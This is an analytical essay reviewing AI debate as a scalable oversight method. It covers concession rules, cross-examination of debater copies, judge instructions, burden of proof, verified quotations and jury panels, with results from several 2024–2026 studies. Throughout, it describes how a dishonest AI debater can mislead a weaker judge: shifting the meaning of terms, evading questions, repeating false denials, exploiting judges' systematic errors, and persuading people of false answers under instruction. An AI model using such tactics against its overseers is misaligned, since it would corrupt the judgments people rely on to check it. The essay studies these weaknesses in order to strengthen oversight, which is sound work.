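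A debater may also concede a point and keep defending its answer anyway. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate about a puzzle in which a player has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The debaters had to identify the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6, which is 3 + 3, but never produced a calculation that used 6 and reached 24. In its last two statements, it called Claude's solution "valid" and objected only that the fractions made it complicated. It also claimed that 3 × 7 + 3 used all the numbers, just after Claude had pointed out that it uses only three of them.

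The judge chose 3/7, but GPT-4o's admission changed nothing because the rules required both models to defend their answers to the end. If concessions had been binding, Claude could have cited the admission, and the models would only have had to discuss whether any solution used 6.

The second kind is concession by silence, where a point a debater drops counts as granted. Hamblin's commitment stores work this way. The rule is useful against debaters who ignore questions, as the dishonest side often did in the free-form physics debates. It doesn't constrain Alice, who can answer every point with "9 is prime", and it may hurt Bob. If she fits ten short objections into one statement and he has room to answer three, the other seven count against him.

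The developer can protect Bob by limiting the number of objections or by ignoring any that come without a reason. The developer can also apply this idea to Alice. If repeating a denial without a new reason counts as silence, her "9 is prime" no longer answers Bob, and his point is treated as granted. This is close to the munazara rule that an unsupported rejection is "not heard". It is still hard to tell a new reason from a reworded old one.

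Bob can also get a commitment by asking questions, as Greek questioners did. If Alice grants both of his premises before he states his conclusion, she is committed to the conclusion. But a capable opponent will see where the questions lead and stay vague until she knows which answer helps her.

### Cross-examination

The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates met a vague debater of this kind. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that water would spill over the side when the air escaped, because the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) would increase.

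"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but that doesn't happen. The dishonest debater could say he had meant only the ice when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, and the ice and the air when she challenged the claim about spilling. She could explain the trick to the judge, but doing so in a few hundred characters was hard and didn't work reliably.

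The researchers' solution was cross-examination, which works like this:

1. When a debater makes a claim, the system keeps a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent questions the copy outside the main debate. The copy has seen nothing that either side said later, and it can't communicate with other copies.
3. The opponent can put the same question to several copies.
4. The opponent quotes any useful answers to the judge, who doesn't read the rest.

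The honest debater can now ask a copy whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. If it answers "only the ice", she challenges the claim that water will spill. If it answers "the ice and the air", she challenges the claim that the displacement increases. The copy can't choose the more convenient answer because it has no information about which claim she will challenge.

The dishonest debater might answer at random. If each copy is equally likely to choose either meaning, the chance that five copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the honest debater will nearly always have two contradictory answers to quote to the judge. If each copy instead chooses one particular meaning 90% of the time, five copies will contradict one another in only 41% of cases, but twenty will do so in 88%.

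The dishonest debater's remaining option is to refuse to answer. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to meet any fair complaint about its wording, and quote his refusals to show that he is being evasive. If he won't say whether a claim is true, he also shouldn't be able to rely on it later in his own argument. The researchers were hopeful about this, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

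Cross-examination also helps in theory. With a polynomial-time judge, it raises the limit on what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Cross-examining copies of Alice exposes her only if their answers conflict with her claim. If her copies agree that 3 times 3 is 9 and that no product of two smaller numbers is prime, Bob can quote both answers beside her claim that 9 is prime. But if every copy says that 3 times 3 is not 9, he has no inconsistency to show. Alice has still committed to that false answer, however, and the judge can check the multiplication.

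The method could also catch honest debaters. Two copies of an honest debater might give the same answer in different words, or disagree about an obscure question barely related to the debate. Yes-or-no questions reduce the first problem but not the second. In training, a dishonest debater does best when its answers are hard for the opponent to predict but easy for its own copies to match. The researchers thought the resulting game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a stable strategy.

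They also sketched a version for human debaters. Each debater has a teammate who leaves the room before the argument begins. A debater who thinks the other has changed the meaning of a term can challenge it. The opponent's teammate then defines the term, and the challenger's teammate tries to tell that definition apart from the one the opponent gave in the debate. If the guess is correct, the challenger wins the whole debate. Readers soon noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a debater with a 2% chance of convincing the judge could raise her chance of winning to 50% by making a groundless challenge.

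### Absent, conceded and contested objections

The judges in the physics debates were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could accept as true any claim that both sides agreed on. This saves the judge a lot of work, but it makes a mistaken concession very damaging. If Bob wrongly concedes that 3 does not divide 51, the judge will treat that as settled.

The designers of cross-examination were also unsure what a judge should conclude when an opponent raises no objection to a claim, or when the debater concedes or contests an objection. When a debate ended because no contested objection was left, they told judges to take into account that the debaters had conceded every objection and had no more to add. They were fairly sure this was not quite the right way to read the record.

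The judge's interpretation depends on how debaters decide what to concede, but debaters decide that by predicting how the judge will interpret it. If Alice has a 10% chance of winning, she gains from raising any objection that would improve her chance, even if the objection is probably false. A contested objection may therefore show only that one side expected to lose.

Bob's concessions can mislead the judge in a similar way. Suppose Alice raises a false objection on a side issue. If Bob concedes it, he will still win 90% of the time. If he contests it, the debate will continue on that issue, where he expects to win only 85% of the time because it is tedious to explain. He therefore does better to concede. The judge should take his concession to mean that the objection does little harm to his case, but a judge instructed to accept whatever both sides accept will take the objection to be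 true.

The best reading for the judge therefore depends on the rewards for conceding and contesting, which the developer can change.

### When it pays to concede

A simple calculation shows what those rewards would have to be. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose winning is worth 1, conceding is worth 0, and contesting the point to the end and losing is worth −c. The judge picks the wrong side with probability e.

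If Alice is wrong and contests, she wins only when the judge errs. Her expected reward is:

e − (1 − e)c

She does better to concede if this is below 0, which means that c must be greater than e/(1 − e).

If Bob is right and contests, he loses only when the judge errs. His expected reward is:

(1 − e) − ec

He should keep contesting as long as this is above 0, which means that c must be less than (1 − e)/e. The penalty has to fall between the two limits:

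| Judge's error rate (e) | Penalty above which a wrong debater concedes | Penalty below which a right debater keeps contesting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 49 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

If the judge errs 10% of the time, any penalty between 0.11 and 9 separates right debaters from wrong ones. The range narrows as the judge gets worse and vanishes at 50%, because the judge is then only guessing and right and wrong debaters have the same chance of winning.

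In the simplest version of debate, losing is penalized no more than conceding, so c is 0 and Alice has no reason to concede. Even a small extra penalty for losing would change this when the judge is good. The developer could instead leave c at 0 and reward debaters for conceding. With a 10% error rate, a reward between 0.1 and 0.9 would persuade Alice to concede but not Bob.

These figures assume that each debater knows how likely the judge is to err and which side is right. In practice, a debater acts on its own estimate of its chance of winning, p, and contests when p is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters put their chance at 83% on average after the final speech, and at that level a debater concedes only if c is about 5 or more. A penalty high enough to make overconfident debaters concede can also make honest debaters concede when they are right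 but unsure. With a penalty of 5, for example, a debater who is right but only 80% sure will concede.

The debater's estimate also depends on the point. A judge might be wrong about a hard physics problem 40% of the time but hardly ever about 3 times 3. A modest penalty is therefore most likely to work on obvious facts, provided the debater expects the judge to check them.

### Letting debaters change their answers

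A developer could also remove the reward for winning and ask both models to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Disagreement Resolution, which draws on the way human mediators help people settle disputes. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice problems, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The method has four steps:

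1. Each model answers the question independently and gives its reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says which of them has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. If they still disagree, they repeat steps 2 and 3, up to a limit of five turns.
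4. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads their final positions and decides. It may reject an answer on which they agree.

Listing the conflicts is meant to find the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each move a model makes in step 3 is one of four actions, depending on whether the model was right before and after the move. The table gives each action as a percentage of the model's moves.

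| Action | Answer before and after | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Right, right | 5.8 | 31.4 | 15.1 | 44.2 |
| Recovery | Wrong, right | 50.3 | 21.2 | 43.4 | 18.9 |
| Overthinking | Right, wrong | 36.1 | 24.9 | 22.1 | 16.2 |
| Stubbornness | Wrong, wrong | 7.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 20.8 |

Stubbornness, which is only possible when a model is wrong, made up between 7.8% and 22.5% of all moves. When they held a wrong answer, Claude and Kimi kept it about half the time, GLM about 31% of the time and GPT-4o about 13%. GPT-4o also gave up the right answer about 86% of the times it had one, so its low figure reflects a readiness to switch answers, whether right or wrong.

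The process can end in three ways. In a truth consensus, both models settle on the right answer. In an agreement trap, they settle on the wrong one. In a disagreement collapse, they still disagree when the turns run out. Debate, as Jiang and colleagues define it, always ends in disagreement because neither side may change its answer.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B served as judges for both methods. They also answered the questions without any help, and after reading five turns of argument from each model, with neither model seeing the other's arguments. The table compares the percentage of right answers in each setup, averaged over the judges and question sets.

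| Pair | Judge alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution averaged 62.1%, against 49.2% for debate without concession. It did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. When the researchers balanced the questions so that each model in a pair was right about half the time, it did better in 11 of 12.

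The debate figure is low. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored 50%. On average, the debates didn't help these judges choose between the answers. With GPT-4o and Claude, the advantage of Disagreement Resolution was largest for the weakest judges and became a small disadvantage for stronger ones. So letting the models concede helps most when the judge can't follow the argument, and it should help much less when the judge can check the fact, such as 3 times 3.

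The judges also accepted almost any agreement. GPT-4o-mini could reject an agreed answer but followed it in 605 of 607 cases. The models agreed at least 96% of the time, so nearly all the remaining errors must have been agreement traps. For GPT-4o and Claude, about four questions in ten ended in one.

Confidence was a poor guide to which models should have conceded. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75%, "medium" as 50% and "low" as 25%, and scored each rating by its squared distance from the truth. Their scores imply that GLM-4.6 rated its confidence as high at least 91% of the time when it kept a wrong answer, and at least 93% of the time when it kept a right one. A model that is equally sure in both cases can't use its confidence to decide when to concede. Telling a model to seek agreement, or to resist it, made almost no difference to accuracy on the one question set where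 they tested this.

In this study, the stronger model in each pair averaged 64.6% when answering alone, compared with 62.1% for Disagreement Resolution. An overseer who knew which model was stronger could therefore have done slightly better by trusting it and skipping the discussion. GLM and Kimi were an exception, as their discussion scored 67.6% and Kimi alone scored 64.9%.

The second limit matters more for Alice. Jiang and colleagues assume that models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say both methods are vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. The experiment involved no training, so a model gained nothing by refusing to change its answer. If Alice were one of the pair and trying to make her answer prevail, she could repeat it every turn until the other model adopted it. She would probably succeed against a partner that changes its answer as readily as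 GPT-4o.

### How often models concede when told to persuade

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, in which models had instructions to win. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. After each conversation, the person answered the question again.

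This was closer to consultancy than to debate, but the person could question the adviser and often disagreed with it, so the adviser had many chances to concede.

When the person had started with a different answer, the model won them over 71% of the time if it didn't concede and 8% of the time if it did. Conceding doesn't explain the whole difference, since a model may have conceded because the person had a strong argument and was unlikely to change their mind anyway. Still, the gap gives a persuader a reason to avoid conceding.

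The rate of concession varied a good deal between the experiments:

| Experiments | Adviser | Conversations with a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | GPT-4.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 8.1% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0 of 702 |
| 4 | People | 6.4% (39 of 614) |

Experiment 3 was harder for the model because, in each person's last conversation, it had to argue against the right answer that the person had been surest of. For experiment 4, Jones and colleagues dropped the questions on which models had conceded most often. This explains only part of the fall in concessions to zero, since GPT-4.5 had conceded on the remaining questions in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. The researchers think GPT-5 may follow instructions more strictly.

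They had also changed the instructions to try to stop the model from conceding, after early tests in which it kept doing so. All these rates are therefore lower than they might have been.

Almost half of the models' concessions came from one question. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the person has to say on which day it reached half its final size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. This question is about as close as the experiment comes to the example of Alice and the number 9, since anyone who understands doubling can check the answer. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model conceded. A plain contradiction seems to make a false answer harder to defend, at least for a model with no reward for defending it.

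GPT-4.5 also conceded more as a session went on, from 0.8% of first conversations to 9.0% of fifth ones. Models may follow instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. Pressure from the other person did not cause every concession. About a fifth of them came in the model's first message, and in 14 of the 119 cases the model corrected someone who already agreed with it.

Some advisers never argued for their assigned answer, in 3.5% of conversations with models and 9.1% of those with people. Most of them didn't say that they were giving up, so a rule that recognised only explicit concessions would have caught only about a third of these cases. The person was much less likely to be persuaded in these conversations too.

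### The case for forbidding concession

Many debate experiments don't let debaters change sides. Carro and colleagues gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one, and required each to argue consistently for its statement. They did this because developers train models to be truthful, so two models might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. The judge would then have no real disagreement to decide, and the experiment wouldn't measure how well judges choose.

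There is also a good safety argument for the rule. A debater that has to defend the right answer to the end can't be talked out of it, so that answer stays in front of the judge. In Disagreement Resolution, models often abandoned right answers, and once both had agreed on a wrong one, the judge almost never recovered the right one. The rule protects the overseer when the honest debater is weak, and when an opponent wins points by repeating them.

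But the rule also makes Alice's denial compulsory, so the judge can't treat it as evidence of dishonesty. In training, the developer would reward her for getting better at denial. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, which suggests that newer models can easily follow such a rule.

Forbidding concession may also discard good evidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models defended true and false answers about equally often, but 118 of their 119 concessions came when they were defending a false answer. A concession in those experiments therefore almost always meant that the model's assigned answer was wrong.

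Concessions in Jiang and colleagues' study were much weaker evidence of which answer was right. When GLM changed its answer, it moved from wrong to right about two times in three. Claude moved from right to wrong slightly more often than the reverse. The two studies probably differed because GPT-4.5 could usually work out the right answer but had been instructed to argue for another, so it conceded by giving up the answer it had been assigned, whereas Claude had given its own best answer to a very hard question and could easily be persuaded of a worse one.

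This suggests treating concessions differently according to what the debater concedes. A developer could require debaters to defend their overall answers to the end but allow them to concede particular points, and penalise them for contesting evident facts and losing. Bob could not then be talked out of his total of eight, and Alice would have a reason to admit that 3 times 3 is 9. If a debater still abandoned its overall answer, the developer could have a fresh copy defend that answer for one more round before the judge accepted the agreement. The extra round would take time, but it would give the judge a chance to catch an agreement trap.

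Such a rule would apply only to facts that the judge can verify. On a disputed physics problem, the developer can't penalise a debater for denying a clear fact, because nobody has yet shown which side is right.

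## Rules for judging a debater who denies what the judge can see

If Alice won't concede that 9 is not prime, the judge has to decide the point. The 2018 instruction to reward the most useful true statement is little help here, because a judge could multiply 3 by 3, see that Alice is wrong, and still find her other arguments more useful than Bob's.

The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates gave their judges more definite instructions, which they published in 2020:

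1. Assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads.
2. If there is compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled you, decide against that debater.
3. If both debaters agree on a claim, take it to be true.
4. Decide who won the final round, and use earlier rounds only for context.

### Why a flat denial loses

In these debates, the honest debater defends the right answer and never misleads. Alice and Bob give different totals, so at most one of them is honest. Assuming that one of them is, the judge only needs to rule out the other. The judge multiplies 3 by 3, finds that Alice's claim about 9 is false, and concludes that Bob is honest. Bob wins with his total of eight, although the judge never counted the primes.

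Alice can't change the verdict by repeating herself or sounding certain, because it depends on a multiplication the judge does alone. The judge also doesn't have to compare the strength of two whole cases, which the researchers thought could be much harder than finding evidence of a lie.

They knew that the assumption would sometimes be false, but they argued that the instructions only need to make honesty the best strategy. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater that wants to win should be honest, whatever the judge would do if both sides lied.

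That argument describes where training should end up, and the researchers had not worked out how the assumption would affect training before that point. Early in training, both debaters will often say false things. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies a little less gets no reward for it. A developer could instead make the first debater caught in a falsehood lose. The one that lies more often will usually be caught first, so lying less would improve a debater's chance of winning. But this works only if the judge also punishes falsehoods on side issues, since a debater caught in a falsehood will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

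### When both debaters are wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob are counting the primes up to 19, and both think that 2 is not prime because it is even. Bob counts 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and answers seven. Alice counts the same numbers plus 9, and answers eight, which happens to be right. They narrow their dispute to whether 9 is prime. The judge multiplies 3 by 3, correctly rules that 9 is not prime, and declares Bob the winner even though his total is wrong.

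The judge wrongly inferred that Bob was right because Alice was wrong, and wrongly left out 2 because neither debater objected. The researchers could reply that training should teach Alice to point out that 2 is prime, since she would have won by doing so, but she can only do this if she knows it. When Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they probably have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the judge gets no more warning than in an agreement trap.

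The developer could let the judge reject both answers. That would have stopped the judge from accepting the false total of seven, but it would also give Alice the equivalent of a draw, which is better for her than losing. Once she expects to lose the debate because of the dispute about 9, she can use her remaining statements to try to discredit Bob as well.

### Weighing the debate, the final claim or the burden of proof

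A judge who weighs the whole debate decides which answer is more likely after considering everything both sides have said. People normally judge arguments this way, and it makes sense because a debater who is wrong about one detail may still have the right answer. But this leniency also protects a debater who denies clear facts. If Alice is defending a long report and denies one plain fact in it, the judge may become only slightly less confident in her report.

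Weighing the whole debate also gives style more influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, such as by adding professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the story's evidence. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The true shift could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. Of the rewritten debates, the researchers used only those that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches might have less effect.

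Deciding only the final claim leaves less room for this. The judge who multiplies 3 by 3 doesn't need to form an opinion of Alice's jargon. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about an experiment described below, says the hope behind this method is that judges can "falsify local claims as a proxy for global claims". The final claim is a good proxy only if the answer depends on it. Otherwise, a debater with the right answer can lose the debate over one bad supporting argument that the answer didn't need.

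Neither method makes Alice say anything the judge can check. Suppose the question is the sum of a thousand numbers, and the judge can only add two at a time. Alice says the total is 92,000 and refuses to give the totals of the two halves. Bob gives a different total and breaks it down at every step. If a debater loses only when a claim is proven false, Alice is safer than Bob, because nobody can directly check her one claim, while she can attack any of the dozens he has made.

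A burden of proof closes this gap by making debaters lose any claim they don't support. If one side carries the whole burden, the other can deny everything, as described earlier, so it works better if the burden can move during the debate. For example, Bob must support his claim that 9 is not prime. Once he points out that 9 is 3 times 3, Alice must identify an error, and she loses the point if she only repeats her denial. Taşköprüzade's rules move the burden in much the same way. Developers can also give the burden to one debater for certain kinds of claim, as Kenton and colleagues did when they told their judge that the solver must prove any advanced results it cited.

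Combining two rules seems best for dealing with Alice. The burden of proof forces her to make specific claims, and judging only the final claim prevents her from winning on her other arguments if that claim is false.

### Quotations the judge can trust

Multiplication is easy to check, but many disputes are about what a document contains. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. When a debater quoted the story word for word, the interface highlighted the quotation in yellow, so the judge knew it was genuine.

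*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar arrangement with AI debaters. Over several rounds, two copies of a stronger model argued for different answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges, who were people or weaker models, couldn't read the stories. In one version, the judge could ask questions between rounds. Human judges did better than AI judges under every arrangement the researchers tried. The models are old now, but the experiment is still a standard example of debate with hidden evidence.

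Suppose the question is who opened the safe in a story, and Bob quotes "Mara turned the key and the safe swung open." Alice gains nothing by denying that the story contains these words, because software has verified the quote for the judge. She can still dispute what the words mean, for example by saying that Mara was dreaming, but then she has to find a passage that supports this. If there is none, she has given the judge a new false claim and no evidence.

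Verified quotations can also help Alice. If the full sentence is "Oskar told the police that Mara turned the key and the safe swung open", a quotation that leaves out "Oskar told the police that" is genuine but misleading. Verification checks only the quoted words, so the honest debater needs a turn to quote the rest. The judge also has to be able to use the evidence. According to Carro and colleagues, debates of only one or two turns about such stories didn't make judges more accurate in earlier experiments.

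Debate may have succeeded in these experiments largely because the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak AI judge for the answer. A quotation from hidden evidence gives the judge new information, whereas Bob's "9 is 3 times 3" only points to a calculation the judge could already have done.

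### When a fact is evident

A fact can be evident to one judge and not to another. If someone found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a judge with a computer could instantly confirm that their product is correct, but a judge with only a pencil and ten minutes could not.

Debate is also useful only if the judge has some minimum level of ability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits to Irving and Askell (2019). Below that level, Alice and Bob could keep narrowing their dispute without ever reaching anything the judge can decide.

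A judge who can check a claim may still fail to do so. A developer could test for this before relying on a type of claim. The judge would first assess many claims of that type from the evidence alone, without speeches, and would need to get almost all of them right. The developer would then add a confident denial to each claim and ask again. If accuracy falls, the denials are influencing the judge, and claims of that type are not safe as final claims, even though the judge can check them.

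### How people and AI models judged the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct judges who start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and for each topic wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For instance, one debater might argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that it only supported exploratory research. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never flew is likely to choose the second statement, which is false. About half the judges began with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

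Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments, and each person judged one debate or consultancy. In the main debate experiment, judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

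The improvement after debate was statistically clear, but the final accuracy was modest. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates and 80 judged a consultancy. With groups of that size, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Judges were right more often when they were confident. When the researchers combined the debate group with people who later discussed their debates together, 61.3% of all judgments made after reading were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

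AI judges began with much more knowledge. When given no starting belief, the proprietary models were right at least 84% of the time before they read anything. The table shows the percentage of right answers, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 |
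| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically clear. Among the smaller open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, which is no better than chance. The researchers also instructed models before the debates to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60%, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed overall. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false. These results are harder to interpret because a model that kept a false belief may have been following instructions.

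The judges in this study weighed the whole debate. The debaters didn't narrow their disagreement to a final claim, and a layperson couldn't check most of the statements. The study shows that debate can correct some mistaken people, but it doesn't test whether an AI judge would give in to a debater who denies that 3 times 3 is 9.

### A weak judge has to check the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing that, because their judges could see everything they needed. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers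 that a computer could check.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Accuracy overstates the skill of a judge that approves everything. If 60% of solutions are correct, that judge is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points debate added to the judge's score compared with consultancy.

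| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

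The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate clearly helped in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain this, because the debater led by about 9 points in both of the first two code pairings, but debate helped only one of the judges.

Elasky and colleagues found a better explanation in what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked solutions much less often once a critic had joined in, and instead summarised the disagreement, treating the statements as testimony.

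The second part matters most against a debater who keeps denying a clear fact. A judge who reads "9 is 3 times 3" and does the multiplication will rule against Alice. If the judge skips this easy check and notes only that Bob and Alice disagree, the judge gives her denial the same weight as a fact.

When debate helped, it did so mainly by exposing wrong answers. Judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic could point to something definite, such as an input that made a program fail.

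Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. On problems like these, a developer could end the debate after Bob's first objection so that Alice can't repeat herself. Rebuttals may be more useful in training. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver answer its critic almost made up for using a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues' explanation also rests on only five pairings. In the two where debate didn't help, both parts of their condition failed, so nobody can tell from these results whether one part matters more.

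### Errors that judges share

A judge's random mistakes give Alice an occasional lucky win, but a mistake the judge makes every time is more dangerous because a debater can learn to exploit it. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) warns that human biases can cause such systematic errors. It also reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed, and finds that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

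Narrowing can make this worse by letting a debater choose where the argument ends. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of small claims wrong. If Alice has to defend a claim chosen at random, she has a 1% chance of benefiting from the judge's error. If she can search through 100 lines of argument that end in different claims, the chance that at least one ends on a claim the judge gets wrong is about 63%.

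In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks how to strengthen a debate protocol against such errors. He imagines a process too long to run in full, in which a person answers many small questions and a procedure combines the answers. Debate skips most of these steps. Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions, and looks for rules that would still reach the right result. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. This is hard because a developer can measure errors only on claims whose answers are already known, and a debater may find other errors.

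In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues, who describe the paper, tested this suggestion with panels of people and of AI models.

*Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the mathematical case for juries to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, so a jury helps against Alice only if the argument that fools one judge doesn't fool most of the others.

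Carro and colleagues' results for human judges are encouraging but not conclusive. With confidence-weighted voting, the best method, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple voting reached 62.5%. Individuals in the same combined data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate, and voting added one to four points. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing.

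Simple voting by a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% accuracy, and expanding the panel to seven did not reliably improve it. The researchers made this test hard by giving a false belief to the majority of judges in half the panels. In those panels, the vote mostly reproduced the false belief, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted for judges who share a bias. Forcing the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

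Discussion helped only in mixed panels. When seven judges drawn from different models, each with a different assigned persona, discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven Claude judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may have been due to chance. Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one in the Claude panels, but more likely to give up a wrong one in the mixed panels. These results support using diverse panels, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

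These panels faced debaters who defended statements the researchers had assigned. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are more worried about a debater who can look for the claim most likely to fool the jury, a case Carro and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Alice can win over seven judges as easily as one if they all accept confident repetition as evidence.

### Losing a debate for an honest slip

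The 2020 instruction to decide against anyone shown to have lied can make the debater with the right answer lose. Suppose Bob, defending his correct total of eight, correctly says that 15 is not prime but gives the wrong reason, that it is 3 times 4. Alice objects, they narrow the argument to whether 3 times 4 is 15, and Bob loses, so the overseer is left with Alice's incorrect total of nine.

The instruction is about lying, and Bob only made a mistake. But the judge can't see his intentions, so in practice the rule has to apply to any false statement, and a small error can lose the debate. If an honest debater makes 20 checkable statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Careful opponents would win nearly one debate in five by catching an error, and debaters would learn to say as little as possible.

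A graded penalty would be larger the more the debater's answer relies on the false statement. Alice's total of nine is wrong unless 9 is prime, so she should lose the debate for that claim. Bob's total doesn't depend on his bad multiplication, because 15 is also 3 times 5, so he should lose much less. Someone has to decide how much depends on each claim, though, and Alice will argue that very little depends on hers. The judge can keep that dispute short by asking whether the debater's answer could still be right if the claim were false.

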